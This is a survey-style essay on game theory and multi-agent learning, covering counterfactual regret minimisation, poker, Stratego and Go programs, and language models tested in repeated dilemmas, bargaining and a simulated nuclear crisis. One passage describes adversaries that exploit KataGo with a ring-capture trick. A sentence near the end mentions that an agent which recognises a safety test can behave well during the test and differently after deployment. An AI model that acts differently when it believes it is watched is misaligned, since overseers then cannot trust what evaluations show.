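Many AI researchers had tried to prove that their learning algorithms converge to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game when they play against themselves. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2007), Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager asked what purpose this served. A researcher might want to compute an equilibrium, describe how people learn, study which learning rules are stable against one another, coordinate a team or build an agent that earns a high payoff. Convergence in self-play is a natural test for some of these aims but not for the last, since the other agents may not play equilibrium strategies. In a repeated game, the one-shot equilibrium may also be a poor outcome, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

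Powers and Shoham had earlier suggested a different standard, under which a single agent should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, earn at least its guaranteed payoff against anyone else, and do well against copies of itself. In the repository game, an agent could meet this standard by yielding to partners that always push, pushing against partners that always yield, and taking turns with copies of itself.

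The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published several replies in the same year. Peter Stone argued that the critique was too narrow, because many problems that involve several learning agents don't fit usefully into game theory. H. Peyton Young surveyed which kinds of learning lead to Nash equilibrium and which lead only to something weaker. Tuomas Sandholm largely accepted the list of aims. He pointed out that when the rules of a game are known, a direct algorithm often computes an equilibrium faster than learning does, so learning is most useful when the rules are unknown.

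Sandholm also argued that researchers should treat the choice of a learning rule as a strategic decision. In the repository, a developer could release an agent that always pushes. A no-regret partner would learn to yield, so the first agent would earn close to 4 per round and its partner about 1.

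## Programs trained on games with known rules

The rules of poker, Go and Stratego specify every legal move and determine who has won, so researchers who train programs to play these games don't have to guess the payoffs. The programs only have to learn strategies. Most successes have been in two-player zero-sum games.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Many strong poker programs use *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced as a way to solve large game trees. A player could apply a no-regret rule to complete strategies, but a large tree has far too many of them. CFR instead keeps a tally of regret for each action at each information set. After $T$ rounds of self-play, the tally for action $a$ is

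$$R_T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\bigl[v_t(a)-v_t\bigr].$$

Here $v_t(a)$ is the player's expected payoff from this point if it takes action $a$, and $v_t$ is its expected payoff if it follows its current strategy. The weight $w_t$ is the probability that play would reach this point, given chance and the opponent's strategy, if the player did everything it could to get here. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its tally, and actions with negative tallies get probability zero. If no tally is positive, it chooses each action with equal probability.

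When the first player in Kuhn poker checks with a queen and the second player bets, folding gives the first player −1. Calling gives 2 against a jack and −2 against a king.

- *Round 1.* Both players start by choosing evenly everywhere. The bet is equally likely to come from a jack or a king, so calling is worth 0, folding −1 and the even mix −1/2. The first player gets a queen a third of the time and the second player bets half the time, so $w_1=1/6$. The tallies are 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding.
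- *Round 2.* Only calling has a positive tally, so the first player always calls. The second player's own tallies now make it bet with every card after a check, so $w_2=1/3$. Calling is still worth 0, and its tally stays at 1/12. The tally for folding drops by 1/3 to −5/12.
- *Later rounds.* Frequent calling makes it expensive to bluff with a jack, so the second player eventually bluffs less. A bet then usually means a king, and the tally for folding starts to rise. If the tallies reached 3 for folding and 1 for calling, the first player would fold three-quarters of the time.

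In round 2, the first player bets with every queen, so it never reaches this decision. It can still update its tallies because $w_t$ does not depend on the player's own earlier moves.

The strategies can keep changing from round to round, but their average approaches an equilibrium. For each decision, the average gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own moves made that decision more likely to arise. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the largest positive tally at each information set, and that average regret over $T$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

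To see why low regret leads to equilibrium, let $u$ be the first player's payoff, $\bar u$ its average over all rounds, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the two players' average strategies. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, then

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)\le \bar u+\varepsilon, \qquad \min_y u(\bar x,y)\ge \bar u-\varepsilon.$$

The first player can get at most $\bar u+\varepsilon$ against the second player's average strategy $\bar y$. Its own average strategy $\bar x$ guarantees it at least $\bar u-\varepsilon$, but only because the second player's payoff is the negative of the first's. Neither player can therefore gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching from its average strategy.

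### Measuring a strategy by its worst opponent

The standard measure of how close two strategies $x$ and $y$ are to equilibrium in such a game is their *exploitability*:

$$\frac{\max_{x'}u(x',y)-\min_{y'}u(x,y')}{2}.$$

Exploitability is the average payoff of an opponent that plays a best response to the program and takes each side half the time. It is zero only in equilibrium. A win rate can be very misleading. For example, a program that always plays rock wins every game against a training partner that always plays scissors, but its exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

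Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues tested CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has almost $10^{18}$ states. They merged similar card sequences to get a game with about $1.65\times10^{12}$ states and ran CFR for two billion iterations. In this smaller game, the resulting strategy's exploitability was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player that always folds loses 750 thousandths. In real hold'em, an opponent could also exploit differences between hands that the program treats as identical.

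### From poker to Stratego

Later poker programs also searched for better strategies during play. In 2017 Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player hold'em, and Pluribus later beat professionals at six-player tables. Their search methods relied on the small number of possible hidden hands, which is only 1,326 per player in Texas hold'em. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways.

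DeepMind's DeepNash, announced in 2022, learned Stratego by self-play and did not use search. According to *Stratego Master*, it won 97.1% of 800 games against other programs and 84% of its games against human experts on the Gravon platform, where it ranked third. DeepMind (2022) said that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. But Stratego is far too large for anyone to compute how exploitable DeepNash is, and the best humans remained stronger.

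Ataraxos overtook them in 2025. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-game match in which Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the reinforcement learning used about 1/500 as much computation as DeepNash's.

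Ataraxos uses a *policy-gradient* method, which raises the probability of actions that do better than expected. Each update looks for a policy π that maximises roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t),$$

where $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, $\pi_t$ is the current policy and KL measures how far apart two policies are. The second term keeps the policy close to a reference policy ρ, which for Ataraxos's moves is close to random play. The third term limits the size of each update. Both restrain the cycles that self-play can otherwise produce. Ataraxos starts with large updates and a strong pull towards ρ, then reduces both during training.

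A second network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of those pieces, plays out candidate moves and updates its policy once more for that decision only.

Obscuro uses search to play Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) estimate that reasoning from common knowledge could involve $10^{18}$ positions. Obscuro avoids this by dropping any position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. It then runs a variant of CFR on a small sample of the remaining positions. It beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4.

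Obscuro's success does not show that it plays an equilibrium strategy. As in the email game, higher levels of knowledge can matter, and Zhang and Sandholm accept that their shortcut is not always sound in theory. Obscuro also plays the latest strategy it has calculated, although the convergence proof covers only the average of those strategies. It then chooses only among the one to three most likely moves, and scored 70.2% against a version without this limit.

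### Do specialised algorithms help?

Many researchers believed that ordinary policy-gradient methods would fail in games with hidden information. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring exploitability exactly in five games, each with millions of information sets. The games were Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

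Rudolph and colleagues compared three general policy-gradient methods with four specialised algorithms, including a neural version of CFR and the method behind DeepNash. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm on each game, then repeated the five best settings with new random seeds, for about 7,000 runs. None of the specialised algorithms outperformed the general methods, and most did much worse. The researchers caution that four of the games are similar, that they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and that longer training might change the ranking.

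Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) also provided some theoretical support in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. They proved that one policy-gradient method approaches an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with an added penalty like the one in Ataraxos. The guarantee covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last.

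An even simpler method worked for Generals.io, a strategy game in which players build armies under fog of war. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy only against its current self, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. They deployed a running average of the network's parameters, which usually played better than the latest version. They suggest that the average may retain good responses to opponents that the latest version no longer plays. The CFR proof does not apply here, because averaging parameters is not the same as averaging strategies.

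### Strong programs that lose to weak ones

Go is a two-player zero-sum game without hidden information, but superhuman Go programs can be highly exploitable. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues held the policy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, fixed and trained adversaries to beat it. Their best adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side would average 0 under optimal play, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.94.

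The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring. KataGo usually doesn't detect the threat until it is too late to save the ring. The adversary is otherwise so weak that human amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, repeatedly training it against new adversaries, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries still beat every defended program, mostly with variants of that attack.

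Such rings probably came up rarely in KataGo's self-play, because its training opponents had no reason to aim for them. The same could be true of unusual positions in Stratego or Generals.io. Niemeijer's 20 games were a much less thorough search for weaknesses than training an adversary would be.

### Conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need temporary allies to make progress. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained an agent by self-play, without human data, on a version in which players can't send messages. The same approach had produced a superhuman agent for a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, however, the agent's strategy was incompatible with those of agents trained on human games, because its moves made sense only to players who shared its conventions.

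The next version, Diplodocus, added a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates human players. Ataraxos uses the same kind of penalty, but its reference policy ρ is near-random play.

The two warehouse robots in the corridor show how this can select a convention. Suppose they get 1 for passing and 0 for colliding, and people keep right 90% of the time. At first each robot chooses either side with equal probability, so both sides are worth 1/2, and self-play without human data could settle on either. With a penalty of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$, the first update instead moves each robot to the human rate of 90%. Keeping right is then worth 0.9 and keeping left 0.1, so the next update raises the rate to about 95%.

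In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than every human who played more than two games. Cicero, also from Meta, added a language model so that it could negotiate. It finished in the top 10% of players in an online league, but its developer described it as human-level, not superhuman, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026).

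### No equally clear test with mixed interests

Exploitability is a useful test in two-player zero-sum games because a strategy with zero exploitability guarantees at least the game's value against every opponent. In games with more players or mixed interests, researchers can still add up how much each player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use this sum to test a version of CFR that also computes players' beliefs. They prove that their algorithm works for two-player zero-sum games but have only experimental results for general-sum games.

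A total of zero means that the strategies are stable together, but each may still do badly with other partners. In the repository game, for example, strategies taken from different equilibria can collide.

Testing against the worst possible partners is a poor substitute. In the repository game, this test favours always yielding, which gives up any chance of the payoff of 4. In Diplomacy, six players cooperating against the seventh can defeat almost any strategy, so the test would barely distinguish a good player from a bad one. Researchers therefore use tournaments, whose results depend on who takes part.

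### When nobody has written down the payoffs

In all these games, the same rules determined the training reward, the winner of each match and the goal of any adversary. KataGo's failure to save its ring of stones can therefore be called a mistake, while the behaviour of a coding agent is harder to judge.

Suppose agent A always yields and its partner learns to push every time. Under the payoffs in the repository table, A earns 1 per round when it could average 2.5 by taking turns, so its partner seems to be exploiting it. But if A's developer cares only about avoiding conflicts, A is doing what it should. An analyst would have to know which payoffs are right before calculating A's exploitability, and couldn't tell from A's record of yielding, which is consistent with both.

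The training methods also need a simulator. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion simulated steps. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to be practical for problems that researchers can simulate quickly and accurately. A simulator of a shared repository would have to include other companies' agents, whose strategies the analyst is often trying to discover.

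## Laboratory experiments with language models in stated games

Experimenters can avoid guessing an agent's payoffs by writing the game themselves. They describe the rules to a language model in words, ask it to choose an action, add the result to the prompt and ask again. They can then compare the model's choices with the predictions of game theory, provided the model's goal is to earn the points on offer.

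The best-known early study is *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) by Elif Akata and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by defecting permanently once its partner had defected, even if the partner went back to cooperating. It did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. Taking turns would be a fair solution, but when GPT-4 played against a script that took turns, it kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only every second round.

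Models improved at the repeated Battle of the Sexes within two years. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the game, while Llama 3.1 405B stayed mostly uncoordinated. All of these models are now obsolete, and their scores mainly show how quickly such results become outdated.

### Similar competitors, very different partners

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with 51,906 trials. Its Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as the game between the two download programs. The prompts used neutral letters such as J and F instead of "cooperate" and "defect", and stated that the game would last ten rounds.

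The models played similarly in games of competition and coordination. Their coordination rates all fell between 62% and 85%. Affonso also reports that they came close to the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies, and to truthful bidding in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a rule that makes truthful bidding the dominant strategy. Their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions of the dilemma.

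The two models at the extremes faced different opponents. Affonso tested 16 mostly small models, including GPT-5 Nano, against one another and against fixed scripts such as tit-for-tat. Nine larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only the scripts, with one trial per combination. Opus 4.6 mostly reciprocated, cooperating 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its average depends heavily on how many of the scripts tend to cooperate. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. The two models would therefore still differ against identical opponents, but perhaps not by a factor of 48.

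The same problem affects comparisons between models from the same developer. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated 69–71.5% of the time and its two small ones about 40%, but only the small ones had played against other models. The clearest evidence that training matters comes from models tested in the same way. Cooperation rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini.

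### The last round

The game had a known length of ten rounds, so backward induction predicts defection in every round. GPT-5 Nano came close, cooperating less than 2.7% of the time in each round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% typically for people.

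Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the best response to some of the scripts, though it differs from what backward induction prescribes. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns $9\times3+5=32$ points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, though he accepts that they may just not apply backward induction. Reciprocity could also explain the numbers. If 59% of Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in the ninth round, the rates at which it cooperates after cooperation and after defection would produce about 57% cooperation in the tenth, even if it treated the last round like any other. An experimenter could separate these explanations by comparing the tenth round of a ten-round game with the tenth round of a longer one, against the same opponents.

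### Level-k reasoning

An equilibrium requires each player to predict the others correctly. *Level-k* models drop this requirement. A level-0 player chooses without thinking strategically, a level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on.

The standard test is the *beauty contest*, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players pick 50 on average, level 1 picks 33.3, level 2 picks 22.2 and level 3 picks 14.8. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, people picked 36.7 on average, so the winning number would have been about 24.5, and a player who worked out the equilibrium and picked 0 would have done badly.

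In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family that was already old by then, across 360 combinations of size, randomness, numerical precision, training and wording. Larger models generally picked lower numbers in the beauty contest, as deeper reasoning would predict, but two of the six sizes did not fit this pattern. The largest model picked 44.4 almost every time. No level of reasoning that starts from 50 gives that number, but it is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the top of the range. Assigning a level to a player therefore requires an assumption about where its reasoning begins.

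Teo's more interesting result comes from a ten-round *public goods game*. Each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and can put any number into a common pot. Every token contributed pays 0.4 to each player, so contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off. People start by giving about half their tokens and then cut back by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, whereas the Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

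The largest Qwen model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described an indefinite game than when it described a finite one, in line with the folk theorem. But it generally kept contributing even in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo concludes that the model associates a level of cooperation with a type of game and doesn't work through the rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation collapsed in the tenth round, which suggests that not all newer models have this limitation.

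### Changing the game to sustain cooperation

When a dilemma is played only once, newer models mostly defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other dilemmas, and told each model to maximise its own points. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, almost always defected. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was one of the Anthropic models that cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's repeated games. This may be because it treats cooperation as worthwhile only if its partner can respond, but the two studies also used different instructions and opponents.

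Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in several ways. In the *repetition* condition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round. In the *reputation* condition, they met new partners but could see the partners' records. A *mediator* could choose on behalf of any player that delegated its decision, and a *contract* could impose payments between players. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

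A simple contract shows why this can work. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If the players agree that a lone defector must transfer 1.5 to its partner, both end up with 1.5 when only one defects. Cooperating is then the best response to either action, because it earns 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector.

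A mediator can achieve something similar without payments. It cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse for a player than defecting.

Each score below is an average over all four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which models with above-average payoffs make up a growing share of the population.

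| Rules | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided the reputation records are detailed enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the large differences in the table are consistent with the theory but don't follow from it. Reputation scored lowest, and more detailed records lowered the score further. Under this rule, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

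Varying the probability of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to repetition. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation whenever the probability is at least 1/2. Every value tested was above this threshold, so the result doesn't show that the models ignored the future. A test at 0.3 would be more informative because it falls below the threshold.

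Some failures look like plain errors. GPT-4o sometimes identified a dominant action but randomised anyway to stay unpredictable. In a stag hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often missed the better equilibrium, in which both players hunt the stag, although hunting hares is safer.

### Groups of up to 256

Querying a model in every round becomes expensive in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore asked three small models to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. These programs are the agents, and they play without querying a model. Because each program is a complete strategy, the researchers could check its response to every possible history of a short game.

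Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 programs for three group dilemmas. Half the prompts were for a strategy that served the group, and half were for a selfish one. Then 512 simulated users adopted programs of the types that had earned more. The group's total payoff was scored from 0% (the lowest possible) to 100% (the highest possible). With groups of four, it settled at 65% in the public goods game, 57% in a game about preventing a disaster and 91% in a game about harvesting a shared resource. With groups of 64, it settled at 4%, 23% and 15%, and more than 80% of the adopted programs were of the selfish type.

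Part of the reason is that contributors lose more in larger groups. In this public goods game, a player who contributes gives up 1 and adds 2 to a pot that all players share equally. The contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four, for a net loss of 0.5, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, for a net loss of about 0.97. Retaliation is also harder, because each program receives only the number of players who cooperated in the last round. It can punish one free rider only by withholding its contribution from everyone.

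Selection destroyed cooperation in these large groups but produced nearly full cooperation under Tewolde and colleagues' mechanisms, in games where two or three players could identify a defector or bind one another in advance. Neither simulation predicts how quickly real users would switch models, but together they suggest that the rules and the size of the group can matter as much as the models.

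### Bargaining, selling and persuading

Real agents usually know things that their counterparts don't, and they can talk. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment with three families of games that have these features. In *bargaining*, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that may shrink with delay. In *negotiation*, a buyer and a seller exchange offers for an item they value differently. In *persuasion*, a seller knows whether a product is good, and the buyer must decide whether to believe the seller's message. The original experiments ran more than 80,000 games between 13 models from 2024 and 2025, varying what the players knew, how long they could play and whether they could write freely.

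Private information reduced trade in the negotiation games. The rate at which the item changed hands exactly when it should was 7 to 13 percentage points higher when the players knew each other's valuations.

The persuasion games test cheap talk. The seller earns 1 from every sale, whatever the product's quality, so in a single round the buyer should ignore the message. A seller that could commit to a rule for its recommendations would do better by lying occasionally. Suppose half the products are good, the price is 1, a good product is worth 1.25 to the buyer and a bad one is worth nothing. The seller could recommend every good product and a quarter of the bad ones, and the buyer would still be willing to follow its advice. Over the 20 rounds of the experiment, a seller's reputation can partly replace such a commitment.

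When sellers could write freely instead of only sending a yes-or-no recommendation, the share of good products sold fell by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the other conditions, and buyers bought more of the bad ones. In theory the format should make little difference, because a yes or no is enough to convey whether a product is good. Shapira and colleagues suggest that free text adds noise where consistent behaviour would have built trust. In bargaining, where there is no fact to be honest about, free text slightly improved results.

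No model was best in every setting, and a model's results depended strongly on its opponent. Human players either beat every model or lost to every model, depending on the game and their role.

*How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected a much larger body of GLEE data, with 298,357 complete games played over 15 days in August 2026 and split roughly equally among the three families. Its five agents were hybrids in which fixed, hand-designed policies made some decisions and Claude Sonnet 5 made others, up to a limit on calls to the model. If the model's answer was late or invalid, a fixed policy took over. The totals therefore describe these combined systems and are weak evidence of how Sonnet 5 would play alone.

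Zhang and colleagues asked whether an agent benefits from a detailed description of its opponent's behavior so far. In Bayesian-game terms, the agent is trying to infer the opponent's type during play. They first used simulated games, in which the description changed the chosen strategy 11% of the time in bargaining, 13% in negotiation and 64% in persuasion. Average scores rose slightly in negotiation, fell slightly in bargaining and stayed the same in persuasion.

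The live tests were too small to show whether the extra information helped. Only games against opponents of the relevant type counted, which left 17 to 50 games per condition in the first round. In negotiation, agents with the extra information scored 1.9 percentile points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −8.4 to 12.2. The intervals for bargaining and persuasion also included zero. In persuasion, the estimate was negative when the information could change only the agent's choice of strategy, and such a change often left the message the same. The estimate was positive in a second test, where the information could also change what the agent wrote or bought.

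### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games. In each turn, both sides publicly announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's current choice. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and an action had a small chance of being more extreme than its player intended.

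Twelve games had a stated deadline. The other nine had no stated deadline but stopped after at most 40 turns. Excluding games against itself, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. On Payne's scale, 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

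The theory of finite games partly explains this. Near a known end, a player has less to fear from retaliation and less use for a reputation, as in the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But in these games the winner was also decided at the deadline. A side that is behind with one turn left will lose if it does nothing, so even a reckless gamble can look worthwhile. Without a deadline, it can wait for a better chance. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed mostly restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign in the final turn.

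Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as the survival of a regime, so the effect of the deadline can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenario. A cleaner experiment would run each scenario with and without a deadline. The random accidents also make the most extreme outcomes misleading. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule escalated its choices, which were a final nuclear warning in one game and a nuclear campaign short of full war in the other.

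The announcements were cheap talk. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, its actions went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but, according to Payne, did not adapt to it. In an equilibrium, they would have learned to expect Claude to go further than it announced.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. This could reflect the models' dispositions or the roles they were playing. Payne's prompts gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and Gemini referred to this description when explaining its erratic choices.

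### Wording, familiarity and the payoffs a model holds

Agents with the same payoffs can play very differently under different instructions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. The whole resource was worth 2 to each agent, and each paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. With two agents, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource and earns 0.9.

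The agents reached the equilibrium when they were prompted to maximise their profit in the current round only. They cooperated under another prompt, which included the fact that everyone gains if all bids fall together and instructions to try low bids, match low bids from others and punish high ones. Yao and colleagues see this as evidence that models can cooperate when they have the right context, but the prompt contained the strategy, so the result mostly shows that the agents could follow it. Kang also found, in a test with Qwen 3.5-27B, that play depends on the reasoning procedure in the prompt.

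Yao and colleagues describe two agents playing a *Cournot* game, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price. Both agents began at the equilibrium output of 5. By the fifth round both had cut output to 3.75, which raised each one's profit from 25 to about 28. Cooperation broke down near the end of the game, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also failed in larger groups if the agents could see only total output, even though an agent needs only that total to calculate its own profit.

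Even a short description of the setting can affect how a model plays. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an older comparison in which GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the story around a game. Teo found no average effect from calling the public goods game cooperative or competitive, but larger models gave less under the competitive wording and smaller ones did not. Affonso randomised the letters and the order of the options, which guards against a preference for a particular label. He also planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal but did not do so at scale.

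Labelling the actions with neutral letters does little to hide a famous game, because a model trained on thousands of discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma can recognise it from the payoffs and repeat a textbook answer. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in this dilemma and suspect that its frequency in the training data may be one reason, although it is also the simplest of their games. Slightly changing a familiar payoff table would be a good test. If mutual cooperation gave the download programs 6 each instead of 3, cooperating would become the best response to a cooperator. A model that still defected against a reliable cooperator, on the grounds that defection is dominant, would be repeating the textbook answer instead of using the new payoffs.

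The stated payoffs may also differ from what the model is trying to achieve. Suppose a model values each of its partner's points at a fixed fraction of one of its own. In the download game, it would prefer to cooperate with a cooperator if that fraction were above 2/3, since $3+3\times\tfrac23=5$, the payoff from defecting. Cooperating in the last round would then not be a mistake. But such a model would also cooperate with a defector, because that requires only a fraction above 1/4, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated after a defection. An explanation of its behaviour therefore has to include how its partner acted. Telling a model to maximise its own points, as Tewolde and colleagues did, makes the intended payoffs clearer, but the experiment then measures how the model plays under that instruction.

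A game with lettered options and points also looks like an experiment. If a model can tell that nothing real is at stake, its choices may not predict what it would do with a client's money, just as an agent that recognises a safety test can behave well during the test and differently after deployment. Presenting the same payoffs as an ordinary work task would help show how much this matters, as long as the new wording doesn't change the game.

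Results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o Mini cooperated half the time in Affonso's games, while the newer GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6% of the time. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. Affonso has published his games so others can run them on new models, but the games can end up in the training data of later models.

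## Estimating payoffs and strategies from trained systems

In the laboratory experiments, the researchers wrote the payoffs into the prompt. For coding agents working in a real repository, nobody has written down the payoffs or the strategies, so an analyst has to estimate both. Strategies are easier to estimate, because an analyst with access to the agents can run them.

### Filling in a table by simulation

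*Empirical game-theoretic analysis* builds a payoff table from simulations. The analyst picks a few strategies for each player, simulates every combination many times and records each player's average payoff. The resulting table, called an *empirical game*, can be solved like any other payoff table. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the approach to studies of automated bidding and pricing around 2000, when researchers could simulate markets that were too complicated to write down as a game.

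Wellman and colleagues' running example is a series of three auctions with three bidders. Each bidder works out how much the next item would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount. The fraction is its strategy, and they tested 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Because the bidders are interchangeable, they needed to simulate only ten combinations to fill all 27 cells of the payoff table, and they averaged the payoffs over 10,000 simulations of each. In the only pure equilibrium of the estimated table, everyone bids 0.3 and earns 51.5. But 0.3 was the lowest fraction they tried, so the table can't show whether 0.2 would have beaten it.

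### How accurate the estimates are

Suppose each developer in the repository has two trained versions of its coding agent, one that yields and one that pushes, and a simulator scores every run from 0 to 4. The true averages are those in the repository table, but the analyst doesn't know them and has to estimate all eight, two for each of the four cells.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent scores is likely to stray from the true mean. If there are $K$ averages, each based on $m$ runs, and the scores span a range of width $c$, then

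$$\Pr(\text{some average is off by more than } \varepsilon)\ \le\ 2K\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/c^2}.$$

With $K=8$, $c=4$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 2,000 runs per cell, the right-hand side is $16e^{-10}$, or about 0.0007. All eight estimates are therefore within 0.2 of their true values with probability above 99.9%.

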